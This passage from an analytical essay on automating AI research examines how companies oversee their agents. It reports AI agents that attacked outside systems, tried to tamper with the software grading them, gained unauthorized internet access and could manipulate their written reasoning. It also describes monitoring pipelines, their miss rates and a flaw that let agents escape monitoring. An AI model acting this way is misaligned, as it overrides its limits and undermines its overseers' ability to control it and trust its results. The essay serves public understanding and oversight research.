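Medicine comes closest to meeting them. If an AI designs a drug through reasoning that no human has followed, the drug still has to go through trials, and regulators can judge it by its effects on patients. The slow trials that limit the pace of progress in Amodei's forecast are therefore also one of its strongest forms of human oversight.

Amodei wants to change this somewhat. In his June essay, he argued for stricter rules on AI models but said that for applications of AI, such as medicine, he worried more that regulation would slow progress than that it would miss important risks. He suggested that AI simulation could replace some of the tests. This could be done responsibly if regulators first compared the simulations with ordinary tests. But if the same AI designed a drug and predicted its side effects, the check on the result would no longer be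 independent.

Results are harder to check in AI research, where the product is another AI model. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, astrangeattractor warns that AI systems doing this research could sabotage safety experiments or tamper with the training of future models. A model tampered with in this way might pass its tests for months. Fist and Khan think the danger would be even greater if a model prone to harmful behaviour were fully in charge of developing its successors.

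Checking results also does nothing about harm an agent causes while producing them. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems unrelated to their task and tried to interfere with the software that graded them. Amodei considers the economic damage minimal but thinks a more capable group with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have since reported similar, less elaborate incidents. In September, another OpenAI research model gained unauthorized internet access. An agent could do any of this and still return a correct answer, so a supervisor who read only the answer would notice nothing wrong.

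### What the pauses cost

After the July incident, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. The September incident led to a second pause of 11 days, which ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

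The two pauses took up 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, or about a third. If OpenAI kept losing a third of its training time, the 18 months of work between September 2026 and its March 2028 target would take about 27 months, and the automated researcher would arrive around December 2028. This estimate is pessimistic because other research continued during the July pause and OpenAI won't have to build the same security improvements twice.

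The restrictions on Astra in August had an even smaller overall effect, because most of the computing power they freed went to other models, which received 17.2% more than before. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra-class models' share of computing power in the workloads it analysed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth after the restrictions, while the total fell by only about 2%. Between 20 July and 6 August, before the restrictions, most of the computing power for Astra-class experiments had gone to testing safety and security improvements.

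A company can therefore restrict its most dangerous model without leaving many chips idle. But the restriction may hardly slow the company down, since researchers can use the chips to improve another model. OpenAI similarly writes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the computing power that new controls free up.

One reply is that tools under human direction could provide much of the benefit with less risk. Fist and Khan's plan would limit the riskiest automated research and move the resources to safety work and applied tools such as AlphaFold. In August, OpenAI's spare computing power went mostly to training and experiments with other models, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any went to tools for biologists. Fist and Khan anticipate this, so their plan includes incentives to move resources as well as limits on the research.

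OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with internet access blocked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI first had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Blocking internet access limits what an agent can do during training and takes none of a supervisor's time, so it avoids the trade-off between speed and checking. It would be less practical for an agent that had to order laboratory materials or search for new papers.

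### Software that watches the agents

If people can't check every action, other AI systems might. Anthropic published figures for August 2026 that show how this works in practice on its most-used internal platform, which has about 30,000 agents. The table combines numbers from Mint and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

| Stage | What happens | Amount |
|---|---|---|
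| Before an action | Software checks every action, usually within seconds, and can block it | About 1 in 47,000 decisions blocked, out of more than a billion in the month |
| After an action | A second system looks for problems in records of the agents' work, including ones that develop gradually across several agents | 1 to 2 records per 1,000 flagged, or about 100,000 a week |
| Human review | People examine the highest-priority cases | About 50 a week |

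The software blocked about 21,000 decisions in the month. The system flagged one or two records per thousand, and people saw about one in every 2,000 of those, or roughly one record in every one to two million. If each case took two hours to investigate, the 50 weekly cases would take 100 hours, which is full-time work for two or three people.

Very little of this is human oversight of what the agents do. It is closer to how a bank handles card fraud, where software checks every payment and staff investigate a few suspicious ones. People decide what the software looks for and can change it when it fails. Most customers would accept that their bank has fraud under control. But banks also learn of fraud their software missed because customers complain, whereas an agent could quietly spoil an experiment without anyone complaining.

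Anthropic's researchers also supervise the work itself. Anthropic rated none of its AI research work as fully autonomous, so presumably a person still directs or approves it. In effect, people check the results and leave software to check the steps. People therefore have much more control than the 50 weekly cases suggest, at least while they have time to check the results properly.

The number of blocked decisions isn't enough to judge how well the software works, because it doesn't include the harmful decisions the software misses. A low number could mean that agents rarely attempt anything harmful or that the software rarely notices when they do. Assuming every blocked decision was harmful, about 2,300 harmful decisions got through in August if the software caught 90% of them, and about 21,000 did if it caught half. Anthropic could estimate the share it catches by planting harmful actions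 and counting how many the software blocks, although planted actions may be easier to spot than those of an agent trying to avoid detection.

Monitoring can work well even when it misses a lot, as long as its misses are independent of one another. If an agent needed ten harmful actions to do serious damage, and the software caught half of them at random, the agent would get through all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. But if the agent found a flaw that let it avoid the software, every action would get through. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found such a flaw when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026, and that agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

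A safeguard may also not be running at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping people build biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from AI acting against people's intentions from "very low" to "low". The filters address a different danger from the agent monitoring, but the lapse shows why outsiders need to check whether safeguards are in use.

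Pachocki thinks one of the most useful kinds of monitoring is getting weaker. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and other software can check it for signs of bad intentions. Kahn reports Pachocki's warning that advanced models can manipulate this reasoning and complete some complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki therefore expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much people trust monitoring. If he is right, companies may soon have agents that could do months of work alone but that they don't trust enough to leave unsupervised for that long.

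### Extending autonomy as evidence allows

A company could gradually reduce its checks, letting agents work alone for an hour, then a day, then a week, and moving on only when there was good evidence that the previous stage was safe. This is probably the best reply to the charge of inconsistency, because the forecasts could still come true, only later. But the approach depends on the quality of the evidence and on someone being willing to stop when the evidence is bad.

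METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and wording, and because people find such things hard to judge. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. Five months later, METR found that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had roughly doubled while people were still doing the most important work.

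*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. Evaluators embedded in the companies could provide better information. Anthropic planned to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and by November some had started work. However, TheZvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of access like an employee's has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

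New models also make old evidence less useful, since even a billion decisions by one model may not show how its successor will behave. If a company replaced its best model every three months and closely supervised each new one for the first month, its best agents would spend a third of their time under close supervision, which would still allow a large speedup. But if gathering the evidence took three months, each model would be obsolete by the time the company trusted it.

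### Pacing the frontier

Amodei called for a slowdown partly to allow more time for this evidence. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to make AI safer. According to Mint, in one week of July 2026 Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development to safety work. Anthropic considers this a conservative estimate and says some safety research needs human expertise more than chips.

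Waiting also does harm. If powerful AI makes biology ten times faster, each year of delay means nine fewer years of progress, at today's pace, by any later date. Patients would have to wait a year or two longer for the resulting treatments, and some can't wait that long. Amodei wrote in the same essay that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, one of which is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". In January he had written that one generation of AI might be building the next autonomously within one to two years. His proposal concedes part of the case against the companies, because he doesn't think today's oversight is enough for at least the most autonomous kind of AI research. He still opposes a pause as neither feasible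 nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. TheZvi objects that he doesn't explain how the company would find this out in time.

Pachocki's position has a similar tension. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common and says that no company has solved monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. But he also thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, which isn't quite right, because a model could find security flaws for people to fix before attackers discover them. OpenAI's agents did this while testing its defences during the pause that ended on 1 October. His argument is weaker if the defensive models themselves escape supervision.

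Some critics accept the case for slowing down but don't trust the companies to do it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he complains about and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Others doubt the warnings themselves. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. If these sceptics are right, AI will be easier to control, but the most dramatic speedups won't happen.

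Competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The letter, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reproduces, describes "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had called in June for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. But Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

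Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds large models, supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce the danger of misuse, but it would do little about the danger from agents inside the companies, where OpenAI's incidents in July and September began.
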